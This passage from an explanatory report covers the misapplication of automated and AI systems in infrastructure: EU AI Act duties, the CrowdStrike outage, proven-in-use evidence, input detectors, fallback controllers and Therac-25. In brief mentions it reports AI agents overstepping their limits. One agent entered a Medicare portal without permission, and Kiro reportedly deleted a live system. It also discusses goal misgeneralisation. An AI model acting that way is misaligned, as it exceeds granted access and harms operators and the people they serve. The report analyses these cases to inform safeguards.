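|---|---|---|
| Narrow knowledge | MYCIN printing advice for a doctor | Ariane 5's main computer swinging the engine nozzles |
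| Broad knowledge | A language model analysing exported plant data | Kiro with an operator's permissions |

Limiting a system's actions usually helps, whether its knowledge is narrow or broad, but limiting its knowledge has mixed results. A program that knows only about antibiotics cannot find a flaw in a web server, but it also cannot recognise that a patient needs fluids. Narrow knowledge makes a system safer when the main danger is what it might set out to do, as with the Medicare agent, and less safe when the main danger is that conditions differ from those the designers expected, as on Ariane 5.

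A system can also cause harm if the safe response is not among the actions it can take. MYCIN could recommend only antibiotics, so it could not have recommended fluids for a cholera patient even if its rules had included the fact that cholera kills through dehydration. Likewise, a controller that is allowed to adjust a pump but not stop it cannot prevent an overflow once the outlet is blocked.

Bengio and colleagues also describe goal misgeneralisation, a problem close to misapplication, in which an AI learns a goal that produces the intended behaviour in training and testing but different behaviour in use. For example, an agent might learn to obtain an answer by any available means, and nobody would notice while every answer was freely available. This could explain the Medicare breach, but so could a goal that OpenAI's staff had specified badly from the start.

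Their main proposal is Scientist AI, a system that would explain and predict events instead of acting on them. It could serve as a guardrail that estimates the probability of harm from another AI's proposed action and blocks the action if the risk is too high. Such a guardrail would have broad knowledge but very limited power. To stop Kiro, however, it would also have needed the local information that the system was live. Blocking an action can also be unsafe, since mistakenly vetoing an emergency shutdown would leave dangerous equipment running.

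### Routing errors inside a broad system

Some broad AI systems consist of narrower parts. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each piece of input to a few of many specialised sub-networks. Other systems route whole questions to separate models, tools or collections of documents. *Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems* (Mars, 2026) argues that a narrow part can therefore be misapplied inside a single product.

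Mars describes two ways this can happen. The router may choose the wrong specialist because the question looks like that specialist's usual work, or there may be no suitable specialist to choose. In both cases the system can produce a confident, coherent answer that is wrong about causes. For example, the router might send a question about inflow, outflow and density on a motorway to a specialist in process control, which would treat the road like the tank in the traffic example and recommend admitting more vehicles to raise the outflow.

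The argument starts from research on human experts, which found that surgeons tend to recommend operations far more often than other doctors do when given identical cases. Mars also predicts that experts will do worse than novices on problems that look familiar but work differently, because novices are more cautious. This prediction is at least consistent with the traffic simulations, in which several trained controllers did worse than fixed timing after they were moved.

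This is still a theory, and Mars presents no new experiments. It also applies less clearly to mixture-of-experts models, because training divides the work among their sub-networks, and the divisions need not match human subjects such as medicine or hydraulics. The argument is more convincing for systems in which engineers label the specialists and route whole questions between them.

Software does have one advantage over human experts, because engineers can record every routing decision and look for bad ones. Mars also suggests consulting several specialists and flagging disagreements, training specialists to be less confident near the edge of their field, and searching for gaps in what they cover. Disagreement is a useful signal if one of the specialists consulted is the right one, but if none is, they may all make the same mistake, as Ariane 5's two inertial units did. A pressure gauge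 would then be a better check than another specialist, because its reading does not depend on any model being right about the plant.

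## Limits set by law, contract and instructions

Rules written by lawmakers and suppliers determine who must check an automated system before it is put to a new use and who pays if it fails. The European Union's AI Act bases duties on a system's intended purpose, while American rules mostly cover the equipment and let the owner decide what the software is for. Suppliers use contracts to exclude dangerous uses, as the security company CrowdStrike did before its faulty update of July 2024.

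### Duties under the EU AI Act

The Act separates providers from deployers. A provider develops or commissions an AI system and puts it on the market, or into service, under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its work. Most of the duties that matter for infrastructure apply to systems the Act classifies as high-risk.

Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to assess the risks of its intended use and its reasonably foreseeable misuse. Article 13 requires the provider's instructions to describe known or foreseeable circumstances in which such use or misuse could endanger people. Together, these articles require providers to document much of a system's design domain.

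*Article 26*, on the European Commission's website, requires the deployer to take measures to ensure that it follows the provider's instructions, and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A deployer that controls the input data must make sure that the data are relevant and representative enough for the intended purpose. If the deployer has reason to think that the system could be dangerous even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities.

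These rules cover the range of inputs and the skill of users, two of the assumptions that misapplication breaks. They cover the behaviour of the controlled equipment only if the instructions mention it. A controller designed for tanks would admit more cars to a jammed road even if the deployer supplied it with accurate, representative flow readings.

Because the provider states a system's intended purpose, it could try to avoid the high-risk duties with a disclaimer. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would make this harder by counting high-risk uses as part of the intended purpose when a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude them. An exclusion in the terms of service would not help a provider whose examples or marketing promote the excluded use.

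### Which infrastructure systems are high-risk

The Act's high-risk list includes safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, rewrote the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Systems used only for non-safety purposes such as convenience or performance do not qualify, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

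The European Commission published its *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) on 19 May, before legislators adopted the amendment. The part on infrastructure applies a narrower test, which requires an AI system to directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure. It gives examples of systems that meet this test and systems that do not.

| Sector | High-risk | Not high-risk |
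|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | AI that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights | Analysis of traffic flow that does not trigger any changes |
| Water | AI pressure sensor in a monitoring system | None given |
| Electricity | Anomaly detection that supports decisions on grid stability or shutdown | Forecasts of imbalances in the grid |
| Gas | None given | Predictive maintenance for pipelines |
| Heating | None given | Patrol robots that can only detect problems |
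| Digital infrastructure | Fire alarm control in a cloud computing centre | Prediction of network load |

Some of these distinctions are hard to apply. The draft treats detecting the need for maintenance as a safety function if neglecting the work could directly lead to physical harm. Yet it excludes predictive maintenance for roads and gas pipelines, on the grounds that other safeguards would still work if the prediction failed. This reasoning is sensible and fits the draft's more general instruction to consider whether a backup could prevent the harm. But a provider who sells the same program to many owners may not know what other safeguards each of them has.

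Excluding the grid forecasting system is more doubtful. The Commission accepts that a bad forecast could affect grid stability and the supply of electricity, but it excludes the system for lack of a direct link to harm. The test in the amended Act is whether failure would endanger health and safety, and it does not mention directness. A long power cut can endanger people, so the final guidelines may need a better reason for the exclusion. The guidelines will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

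### A factory model on city traffic signals

Suppose a company sells a trained model that adjusts the speed of production lines, and its documents mention only factories. A city retrains the model on traffic counts and lets it set the signals. Once the high-risk rules apply, the city will have to answer these questions:

1. Is the model an AI system? It is, because it infers its outputs from the input it receives. A PLC program that repeats fixed timings would probably fall outside the Act.
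2. Is the new use high-risk? The draft guidelines list AI that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights. If the model only gave traffic staff an analysis to consider, the use would probably not be high-risk.
3. Is the road authority a critical entity? The draft applies the infrastructure entry only to organisations that a member state has identified as critical under a separate 2022 directive.
4. Who is the provider? Under *Article 25*, on the European Commission's website, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. Here that is the city.
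5. What must the city do? It must manage the risks, write the technical documentation, assess and declare that the system conforms to the Act, attach the CE mark and register the system, as Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) explains.
6. What must the company do? It stops being the provider of this version, but must give the city technical documents, access for testing, and information about known limitations and ways the system fails.

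The transfer of duties in Article 25 is sound, because the city knows its roads and the company does not. It addresses the kind of testing gap that destroyed Ariane 5, whose inertial unit nobody had tested on the new trajectory. Under a rule like Article 25, the builders of the new rocket would have had to show that the old unit suited it. The company's list of known limitations would be less useful to the city, since a firm that has worked only with production lines is unlikely to know that traffic flow falls above a certain density.

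If a conflict monitor already blocks conflicting greens, the city could argue that the model is not a safety component. The draft's instruction to consider backups gives this argument some support. But the city would be unwise to rely on it, because the Michigan monitor still allowed some harmful commands, and the Commission lists gridlock and blocked ambulances among the dangers of a failed traffic control system.

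Some cities could avoid the high-risk duties entirely, depending on how the question about critical entities is resolved. The draft guidelines also exclude traffic management by public bodies when it is not an essential part of their general activity. A small town might qualify for that exception, although a badly timed signal there is as dangerous to people crossing as one in a capital. The guidelines do not require a critical entity to reveal its status to suppliers, because it can demand a compliant system in its contract instead.

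Another gap is that the company has no duty to help if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A careful company therefore has a reason to put that prohibition in every manual. A city that ignored it would still become the provider, but would have no right to the list of known failures. The exception is fair to a company that never wanted its product on a road, and it may discourage some cities from trying. But it also lets the company withhold information from the cities that go ahead, which need it most.

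The city would also assess its own system, because for traffic signals the provider carries out the assessment. The amendment's explanatory text indicates that, of the uses on the high-risk list, only biometric systems currently involve outside assessment bodies. Self-assessment suits a manufacturer with a testing department better than a city that has just become a provider by adapting someone else's model.

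Some organisations may become providers without noticing. In CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden*, a lawyer at William Fry calls the rule potentially a "massive time bomb". The article describes an employee who screens job applications with Microsoft's Copilot after Microsoft has forbidden that use. A traffic engineer who asked a general-purpose model to run a junction could put a city in a similar position. According to Data Protection Report, an organisation can also become a provider by building an agent for a high-risk purpose. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which should help clarify how much an employee has to do before the employer becomes responsible.

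### What applies now and what legislators postponed

None of these high-risk duties binds the city yet. The amendment postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses on the infrastructure list, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, such as cableways. The delay covers the classification rules and the duties of providers and deployers, including those in Articles 25 and 26. The legislators explained that technical standards and national systems for assessing compliance were running late. The Commission had proposed to link the start of the duties to the availability of standards and guidance, but *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, notes that the legislators chose fixed dates.

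The Act's definitions, its bans on certain practices and its AI literacy duty already apply. The amendment weakened the literacy duty, so providers and deployers must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. A city that used the factory model to control its traffic signals today would therefore have to support training for the operators, but the Act would not yet require it to test the model on traffic.

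If a system is already in use when the high-risk duties begin, they will apply to it only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. If the city switched on the model in early 2027, it would have more than three years to comply. A private road operator that did the same might never have to comply, provided it made no significant changes to the design.

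A test based on design changes can miss misapplication, because a system can end up operating outside the conditions it was designed for without any change to its code, as Ariane's alignment program did. Changing an old system's purpose might bring it under Article 25 even if its design stayed the same, but a gradual change in traffic or a new network connection probably would not.

### The American position

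The United States appears to have no federal equivalent of the EU's high-risk list. The joint guidance on AI in operational technology, which CISA helped write, is advisory, as is the National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI risk management framework. Some industries have binding rules, most of which apply whether or not the software uses AI.

Electricity has the strictest of these limits. Companies that run the high-voltage grid must follow the critical infrastructure protection standards of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which federal regulators approve and enforce. The standards require owners of the more important control systems to restrict access to them and to authorise and record configuration changes. An engineer who replaced a control program with a language model would have to follow that process, but nobody would have to check what the model's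 maker intended it for. The standards generally do not cover local distribution networks.

Water companies have lighter duties. America's Water Infrastructure Act of 2018 requires systems serving more than 3,300 people to assess their risks every five years, including risks to computers and automated equipment, and to prepare an emergency plan. They must certify to the Environmental Protection Agency that they have done both. A utility must therefore consider risks such as an exposed pump controller, but the law does not specify what it must do about them.

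For road signals, the federal *Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices* sets national standards for what drivers see. It recommends, for example, that a yellow light last three to six seconds. An American city using the factory model would have to keep its signals within the manual's requirements, but would not have to declare a new purpose or obtain the maker's list of limitations. Rules about results have the advantage of also covering the older controllers and fixed programs that fall outside the EU's definition of AI.

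At least one state, Montana, has gone further. Its Right to Compute Act of 2025 requires an organisation that lets AI control critical infrastructure to develop a risk management policy that considers recognised standards. The law mainly limits government restrictions on computing, and it lets the organisation develop the policy after deployment. A policy written then could still help operators respond to a failure, but it comes too late to inform the decision about whether to deploy the model there.

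Much of the remaining pressure in the United States comes from lawsuits after accidents, such as *Benavides v. Tesla*. A court can examine one use in far more detail than a general rule can cover, but only after an injury. A verdict about a car also gives a water utility little guidance on which uses of a pump controller a court would consider reasonable.

### CrowdStrike's excluded uses

CrowdStrike's main product, Falcon, monitors computers for signs of attack. On Windows, part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole machine. In its standard terms, the company described its products as "not fault-tolerant" and excluded their use in aircraft navigation, air traffic control, nuclear facilities and life-support systems. It also excluded any use in which failure could cause death, severe injury or property damage.

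On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent its customers a small file of new detection rules. The company's own root cause analysis, published that August, explains why it crashed their computers:

1. The type of rule in the file had 21 fields, but the program on each computer supplied only 20 values to compare with them.
2. Earlier rules of this type accepted anything in the last field, so the program had never needed the missing value.
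3. One of the new rules did require a particular value in that field.
4. The program looked for a twenty-first value, read memory beyond the end of its list and crashed Windows.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many affected machines crashed again each time they restarted, and staff often had to repair them one at a time. Microsoft estimated that the update disabled 8.5 million Windows machines, less than 1% of the total. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, hospitals postponed treatment, and some American emergency call centres lost their computer systems.

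The failure was a defect in Falcon, which crashed on ordinary office computers, the setting CrowdStrike built it for. The same error would have crashed a computer in either a shop or a hospital, and the setting affected only how much harm the crash did.

It is also unclear how many customers had ignored the exclusion. An airline that runs Falcon on its check-in desks and crew scheduling computers is not using it for aircraft navigation. The exclusion's last phrase probably did cover emergency dispatch and some hospital systems, since a failure there could kill someone. But almost any business could suffer property damage when its computers stop, so read literally the phrase excludes much of CrowdStrike's market, and a customer could not have used it to decide which computers to protect.

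The exclusion could have prevented harm only if someone acted on it. A hospital engineer who read the terms might have kept Falcon off a critical machine, or prepared a way to work without it. Some may have done so, but there is no public count. CrowdStrike sells to hospitals and governments, and Falcon could not detect that it was on a dispatcher's computer, so the same file went to computers in both permitted and excluded uses.

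The contract has had more effect on who bears the costs, though mainly through its cap on liability rather than the exclusion. Delta Air Lines, which cancelled about 7,000 flights, put its losses at roughly $500 million. CrowdStrike's lawyers replied that the contract capped the company's liability in the single-digit millions. In May 2025 a Georgia judge allowed Delta to pursue a claim of gross negligence, which such a cap may not cover. Hospitals also postponed operations, and the exclusion neither protected nor compensated the patients, who had signed no contract with CrowdStrike.

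The EU's high-risk rules would probably not have covered Falcon either, even if they had been in force. The Commission's draft excludes AI used solely for cybersecurity, and its example for electricity is a monitoring program that works independently of the systems that control the grid. A program in the kernel of a control room computer is not independent in that way, because if it crashes the computer, the operators lose whatever else was running on it. The amended definition refers to failures that endanger people, so it could cover security software installed in such places.

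### How common use outside the stated purpose is

No published study appears to measure how often people use AI systems, or narrow automated systems generally, outside their stated purpose. The AI Incident Database and similar collections gather reports of harm, mostly from the press. They help researchers find cases, but they seldom record what the maker's instructions allowed, and they leave out uses that went well.

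The closest work, *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) by Inioluwa Deborah Raji, Andrew Selbst and two colleagues, sorts reported failures of AI products by type. Its categories include systems that failed when conditions changed after deployment and systems that could do less than their makers claimed. Both overlap with misapplication, but neither is a count of it, because a product can fail in changed conditions even when its owner follows every instruction.

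Even a perfectly labelled incident database would not show how often systems are used outside their stated purpose. Suppose that 30% of recorded incidents involved such use. It could make up 5% of all use and carry about eight times the risk of ordinary use, or make up half of all use and carry less than half the risk. To distinguish these cases, researchers need to know how people use the systems when nothing goes wrong.

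Researchers have made such a count in medicine. Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford (2006) compared a national survey of American doctors' prescribing with the uses that regulators had approved for 160 common drugs. They found that 21% of use was unapproved, and that most of this unapproved use had little or no scientific support. They could do this because every drug has an official list of approved uses and the survey recorded the reason for each prescription. Infrastructure software usually has no official list of approved uses and no record of the reason for each use.

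Some makers could measure how often their own products are used outside the intended setting. Tesla's cars can distinguish some types of road and record when Autosteer is on, so the company could probably calculate how much Autosteer use takes place away from motorways. The EU's duties for high-risk systems may eventually add reports of serious incidents and documents that state each system's purpose. The incident reports will miss many failures, because the European Commission's text of the Act counts a disruption to critical infrastructure as serious only if it is "serious and irreversible" or also causes other serious harm. The British flight plan failure of 2023, which engineers fixed the same day, might not count.

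## Technical limits and access controls

A technical limit can work even when nobody has read the terms, unlike CrowdStrike's contract exclusion. Most such limits protect against only one kind of broken assumption, so engineers use different safeguards for reused software, unfamiliar inputs, dangerous commands and access by the wrong people.

### What engineers need to know before reusing software

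Leveson and Weiss list the information that engineers need before they reuse software that controls equipment:

- the reasons for design decisions
- the assumptions about the equipment and its surroundings
- links that trace each requirement through the design to the code, and back again
- the original hazard analysis, with the safety limits that it placed on the software

The loss of NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 shows why it matters to record the reasons behind code. Its engineers adapted software from an earlier Mars probe, whose thruster equation included a conversion from imperial to metric units. The earlier team had not documented the conversion, which looked like any other number in the equation. The orbiter had a different size of thruster, so the engineers had to write a new equation, and they left the conversion out without noticing. This account comes from the developers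 and is not in the official accident report.

Unrecorded assumptions caused trouble when a contractor tried to use aircraft GPS receivers in spacecraft. The receivers' documentation explained how the software worked but often not why it was designed that way, and it left out the assumptions that held only near the ground. Some design faults had no effect on flights lasting minutes or hours but could appear on much longer space flights. The Patriot's clock error had also depended on how long the system had been running.

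Leveson and Weiss recommend reusing the specification and writing new code from it, because writing code takes little work compared with proving that old code is safe in a new system. Weiss tested the idea on SPHERES, a set of small experimental satellites. She spent about six weeks building a library of reusable specifications and then assembled a second satellite design and a new control program from it in under an hour. The result is encouraging, but she had built the library herself and checked the new design only in simulation.

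Good documentation helps only if someone compares it with the new setting. It also cannot include assumptions the original designers didn't notice making.

### When a good record counts as evidence

Owners who lack these documents often rely on a system's operating record. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, accepts this record as "proven in use" evidence if it meets certain conditions. The standard grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL). For equipment that runs continuously, SIL 1 requires fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, and SIL 4 requires fewer than one per 100 million hours.

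To count as proven in use, hardware or software must have been used in conditions that are the same as the new ones or sufficiently close, according to an IEC summary reproduced in Omron's *Can An E/E/PE Safety-Related System Contain Hardware And/Or Software*. If the conditions differ in any way, engineers must show by analysis and testing that hidden design faults are unlikely enough for the required safety integrity level (SIL). The 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023) tells users to hold evidence that the application is "clearly comparable", and to record hours, firmware versions and data that separate dangerous failures from safe ones. For reused software, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2016) limits proven-in-use claims to SIL 1 and SIL 2.

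The number of hours required follows from a short calculation. If failures occur at random at a constant rate *λ*, the chance of seeing none in *t* hours is e^(−*λt*). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below *λ*, an engineer needs this chance to be no more than 0.05, which gives

*t* = ln(20)/*λ* ≈ 3/*λ*.

SIL 1 therefore takes about 300,000 hours without a failure. SIL 4 would take 300 million, or about 34,000 years for a single device.

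Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, give the same figures but warn that they apply only if the inputs in the new use have exactly the same distribution as those in the record and the owner has detected every failure. Hidden dependencies can also spoil the comparison. In one assessment they describe, the developer was sure that a program did not depend on GPS, but it soon stopped working properly after the assessors switched on a GPS jammer.

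Ladkin (2013), in *Assessing Critical SW as "Proven in Use"*, describes a hypothetical temperature sensor that has run for more than half a million hours without failure. In its old plants, extreme heat was rare and led to a shutdown, which restarted the sensor's software. A new customer's plant reaches the same heat for a few hours every day without shutting down. The supplier has also fitted new chips that produce more errors in such heat. The errors accumulate until they overflow the memory reserved for logging them, and the sensor fails about once a fortnight. This failure rate is about 300 times the SIL 1 limit, although every temperature is within the sensor's specification.

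An engineer quoted in Holloway's *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"* (2013), a message to a safety engineers' mailing list, concluded from this example that hours of operation have no bearing on software safety, because a fault that one environment never triggers will stay hidden there for a thousand years. He is right about such faults, but a long record under varied conditions is still good evidence about more of the same conditions, though weak evidence about different ones. The standard's guidance was evidently judged to need improvement, since Genorma's *IEC 61508-7 ED3* lists a revised annex on proven in use among the changes in a new edition, with voting due to close in November 2026.

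### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

The simplest protection against unfamiliar inputs is a range check, which compares each reading with fixed limits. It takes little computation and is easy to test. A range check would have caught the number that overflowed on Ariane 5, but it cannot detect when a reading within the limits means something different in the new setting. For example, the same traffic flow can occur on a quiet road and a crowded one.

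Learned detectors are meant to recognise unfamiliar data more generally. They score each input and flag it if the score passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more unfamiliar inputs but causes more false alarms. To compare detectors, researchers usually set each one's threshold so that it catches 95% of unfamiliar inputs, then measure what share of familiar inputs it wrongly flags. A detector that scored inputs at random would wrongly flag about 95% of familiar inputs.

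Results vary greatly with the task. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) tests detectors on learned controllers with nine kinds of disturbance. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports results for several older methods on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. *ICONIC-444* (2026) uses 3.1 million images and a stricter target of 99%.

| Test | Detector | Unfamiliar inputs caught | Familiar inputs wrongly flagged |
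|---|---|---|---|
| *OOD-RL-Bench*, noisy readings | Time-series features | 95% | 0.0% |
| *OOD-RL-Bench*, missing readings | Time-series features | 95% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | ViM | 95% | 32% |
| CIFAR-10 | OpenMax | 95% | 34% |
| CIFAR-10 | ODIN | 95% | 64% |
| *ICONIC-444*, supposedly easy images | Most methods | 99% | Over 30% |

A plant could use the detector for the faults in the top two rows. The error rates in the other rows would make it hard to use. A controller that makes a decision every five seconds makes 17,280 a day, so a 30% error rate would produce more than 5,000 false alarms daily.

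Noise and missing readings are also easier to recognise than a change in how the equipment responds to commands. A tank controller faces this kind of change when it is used to run a road. *OOD-RL-Bench* includes a change of roughly this kind among its nine disturbances, and it was the only one for which the best detector depended on the measure used.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that many detectors meant to flag unfamiliar inputs measure something else. Some treat a model's uncertainty as a sign that the input is new. But a model that sorts cats from dogs may be unsure about a blurred dog, which is familiar, and confident that a fox is a dog. Li and colleagues conclude that even larger models and more data cannot remove some of these errors. Their criticism does not apply to direct measurements of a known physical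 quantity, so engineers who know which assumption might fail should check it that way.

### A simple controller in reserve

Detecting a problem is of little use without a safe response. In the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) traces to a 2001 paper by Lui Sha, the response is to switch to a simpler controller:

1. A complex controller, which may be a trained model, normally runs the equipment.
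2. A monitor compares the state of the equipment with a boundary that engineers worked out in advance.
3. If the equipment approaches the boundary, the monitor switches control to a simple controller whose behaviour engineers have verified.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the aim as limiting the complex controller's authority, so that it acts only while the assumptions behind it hold. This does not require proving that the controller is safe.

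The boundary has to leave the simple controller enough room to recover. Its region of attraction is the set of states from which it can recover. If engineers overestimate this region, the monitor switches controllers too late. Underestimating it makes the monitor interrupt the complex controller unnecessarily, a known problem that *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes earlier designs have tried to reduce.

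Some experimental evidence supports the method. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) applied it to a robot following a path, with several simple controllers to choose from. The robot stayed safe when the researchers deliberately introduced faults, and when its main controller was a model trained to imitate another controller. They tested the method in two kinds of simulation and on a physical robot. But a path-following robot is a fairly easy case, because engineers can write down how it moves and it can usually stop.

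The method fails if the monitor depends on the same faulty sensor as the main controller. ONR's *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), a report for Britain's nuclear regulator, calculates that if five independent sensors are each right 90% of the time, a majority vote is right 99.1% of the time. It then gives a reason to doubt that real errors are independent. One of the best systems for tracking people in video missed about 24% of them in individual frames. If these misses were independent, the system would have picked up nearly everyone within a few frames, but it lost 22% of people for most of the time they were in view, evidently because whatever hid them in one frame also hid them in the next.

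### Therac-25 and the missing interlocks

The Therac-25, a Canadian radiation therapy machine, shows what can happen when a manufacturer keeps the software but removes interlocks like those that protected Michigan's junctions. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) traced the machine's history through lawsuits and government records.

The earlier Therac-20 was built around a machine that hospitals had already used without a computer. It had independent circuits to monitor the electron beam and mechanical interlocks to keep the machine in a safe state. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), decided not to duplicate all of these safeguards in the Therac-25 and relied more on software. One programmer developed that software over several years from an older package, and it included some routines from the Therac-20.

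Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal. Its software ran several tasks at once that shared the same memory, without properly controlling the order in which they read and changed it, so a treatment could depend on the exact timing of events. Leveson and Turner report that the Therac-20 contained the same error that investigators linked to two deaths in Tyler, Texas. The error hurt nobody on the Therac-20 because its interlocks limited the effects.

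This is unusually good evidence for interlocks because the same error existed in machines with and without them. The comparison is imperfect, since the computer had less to do on the Therac-20 and the shared error does not account for all six overdoses.

AECL's safety analysis of March 1983 excluded software errors, on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. It put the chance that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹, without justification. A manager later told users that the software had been tested for 2,700 hours, then clarified that he meant 2,700 hours of use. Even if none of those hours included a failure, the 3/*λ* rule would only support a claim that the software failed no more than about once in 900 hours.

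AECL responded to the second of the six overdoses by changing a switch and telling users that the machine was now safer. In November 1985, before the third overdose, Canada's radiation protection bureau asked AECL for additional hardware interlocks. AECL added hardware safeguards against software errors only after a recall in 1987.

Interlocks also have weaknesses. *The Therac-25*, Leveson's later review of the field, notes that software often controls the hardware backups that remain, so an intruder may be able to reach them. In 2017 attackers got into the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The controllers had a physical key switch to prevent reprogramming, but someone had left it in the position that allowed it. The controllers detected a fault and shut the plant down, which was the safe outcome. Michigan's hard-wired conflict monitor did not have this weakness.

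### Limiting access

Safety standards give little help when people can reach a system that its designers assumed they could not. Genorma's *IEC 61508-1 ED3* shows that the draft new edition requires engineers to consider malicious action when they analyse hazards but otherwise leaves security to separate standards such as IEC 62443. A controller could therefore meet its safety level and still accept commands from an unauthorised person.

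Least privilege means giving each person or program only the permissions needed for their task. A technician who reads pump temperatures does not need permission to change the pump's program. Least privilege limits the damage from a stolen password. But permissions tend to accumulate as people change jobs, so owners have to review them.

Separate network zones limit how far an intruder can move. Owners group equipment with similar needs and allow only specified traffic between groups. In the invented city of 100 junctions, where each has a 1% chance of a weakness, an intruder could expect to control 63 junctions on one shared network. If the city divided them into ten isolated zones of ten, the expected number would be

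100 × (1 − 0.99¹⁰) ≈ 9.6.

The benefit disappears if the intruder takes over a central server that can command every zone.

A one-way data link gives stronger protection. It typically has a light transmitter on the plant's side and only a receiver on the other, so data can leave but nothing can come back. This suits a model that analyses plant data and advises staff, but not one that has to send commands to the plant. Engineers also need another way to install updates, and if they add an ordinary connection, the plant can be reached from outside again.

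Owners can also give AI agents permissions that expire. If an agent needs to change settings for only 20 minutes a week, expiry cuts the time it holds that power by 99.8%, but offers no protection during those 20 minutes. If, as reported, Kiro deleted a live system during an authorised repair, expiry would not have stopped it, but a permission that excluded deletion would have. Expiry would not have stopped the agent that entered the Medicare portal either, because it entered without permission. OpenAI would have needed to block that agent's outgoing connections.

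Evidence that these measures work comes mainly from individual attacks, and no controlled comparison of plants with and without the measures appears to be public. In 2021, ransomware hit the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company. Investigators found no sign that the attackers had reached the pipeline's controls, but the company shut the pipeline for about five days as a precaution. In Ukraine in 2015, attackers used stolen passwords to cross from electricity companies' office networks to their control networks, and cut power to about 225,000 customers. They were able to cross because the link between the networks required only a password.

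### A pump controller proposed for traffic signals

Suppose a city wants to use a pump controller from its waterworks to run the traffic signals at a junction that feeds the one-kilometre road in the tank example. The controller reads only the outflow, can admit up to 3,600 vehicles an hour, and takes instructions from staff through a mobile modem. The new figures are also invented.

A review of the pump's documents should stop the proposal if they record the assumption that a higher level increases the outflow. The designers may have left this out because it is true of every tank with an outlet at the bottom. The proven-in-use conditions are more reliable because they require the city to show that a road is comparable to a tank, even if no one has identified the difference that matters.

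If the city goes ahead, a backup controller could prevent a jam, but only with a separate sensor that measures density. Suppose the backup limits inflow to 2,000 vehicles an hour. Outflow on this road exceeds that at densities between about 25 and 95, so the backup can clear the road if density is still below 95 when it takes effect. The monitor raises the alarm at 60, where flow peaks, but the pump controller is then admitting 3,600 vehicles an hour, so density keeps rising until the backup takes effect.

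| Delay before the backup takes effect | Density reached (vehicles/km) | Can the backup clear the road? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 70 | Yes |
| 2 minutes | 85 | Yes |
| 3 minutes | 115 | No |

The third minute adds twice as many vehicles as the second, because fewer can leave a crowded road. The city could set the alarm at a lower density, or have the backup close the entrance completely, which would clear the road even from 115. Either choice would make more drivers wait elsewhere.

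The next table shows how each type of safeguard would deal with four possible failures.

| Failure | Review before reuse | Input checks and backup | Conflict monitor | Access controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller admits more vehicles to a crowded road | Stops it | Stop it, if they measure density and act in time | No effect | No effect |
| Sensor sticks at a normal value | May reveal the risk | Stop it, if they check that readings vary | No effect | No effect |
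| Controller orders conflicting greens | May reveal the risk | No effect | Stops it | No effect |
| Stranger sends harmful but permitted timings | May reveal the risk | Help only if the road becomes crowded | No effect | Stop it, unless the stranger has a valid account |

None of the four safeguards in the table covers every case. The conflict monitor is the most dependable, but it would not stop the pump controller from jamming the road all day. Access controls would not prevent the jam either, because the harmful commands would come from the city's own equipment.

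### The system-safety objection

Some safety engineers would object to assessing the pump controller's safeguards one at a time. In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) applies Leveson's lessons, including that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety". On this view, safety is a property of the whole system, including its operators and the organisations around it. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) similarly point out that a system containing AI can become dangerous even when every component behaves as intended.

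Dobbe gives four conditions for safe control. The controller needs a goal that includes the safety limits, the ability to affect the process, enough information about the state of the process, and an adequate model of how the process behaves. The pump controller can affect the traffic but fails the other three conditions. Its goal is a steady outflow with no limit on density, it cannot observe density, and its model describes a tank. Testing the controller more thoroughly on tanks would make it more reliable but would not correct these three failures.

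The objection is convincing against anyone who calls a component safe without saying where it will be used. Even an interlock that cuts power to an overheating pump is a good safeguard in most places but not if the pump is cooling a reactor. Single safeguards can still achieve a lot. The Therac-20's interlocks protected patients from a software error that nobody had yet found.

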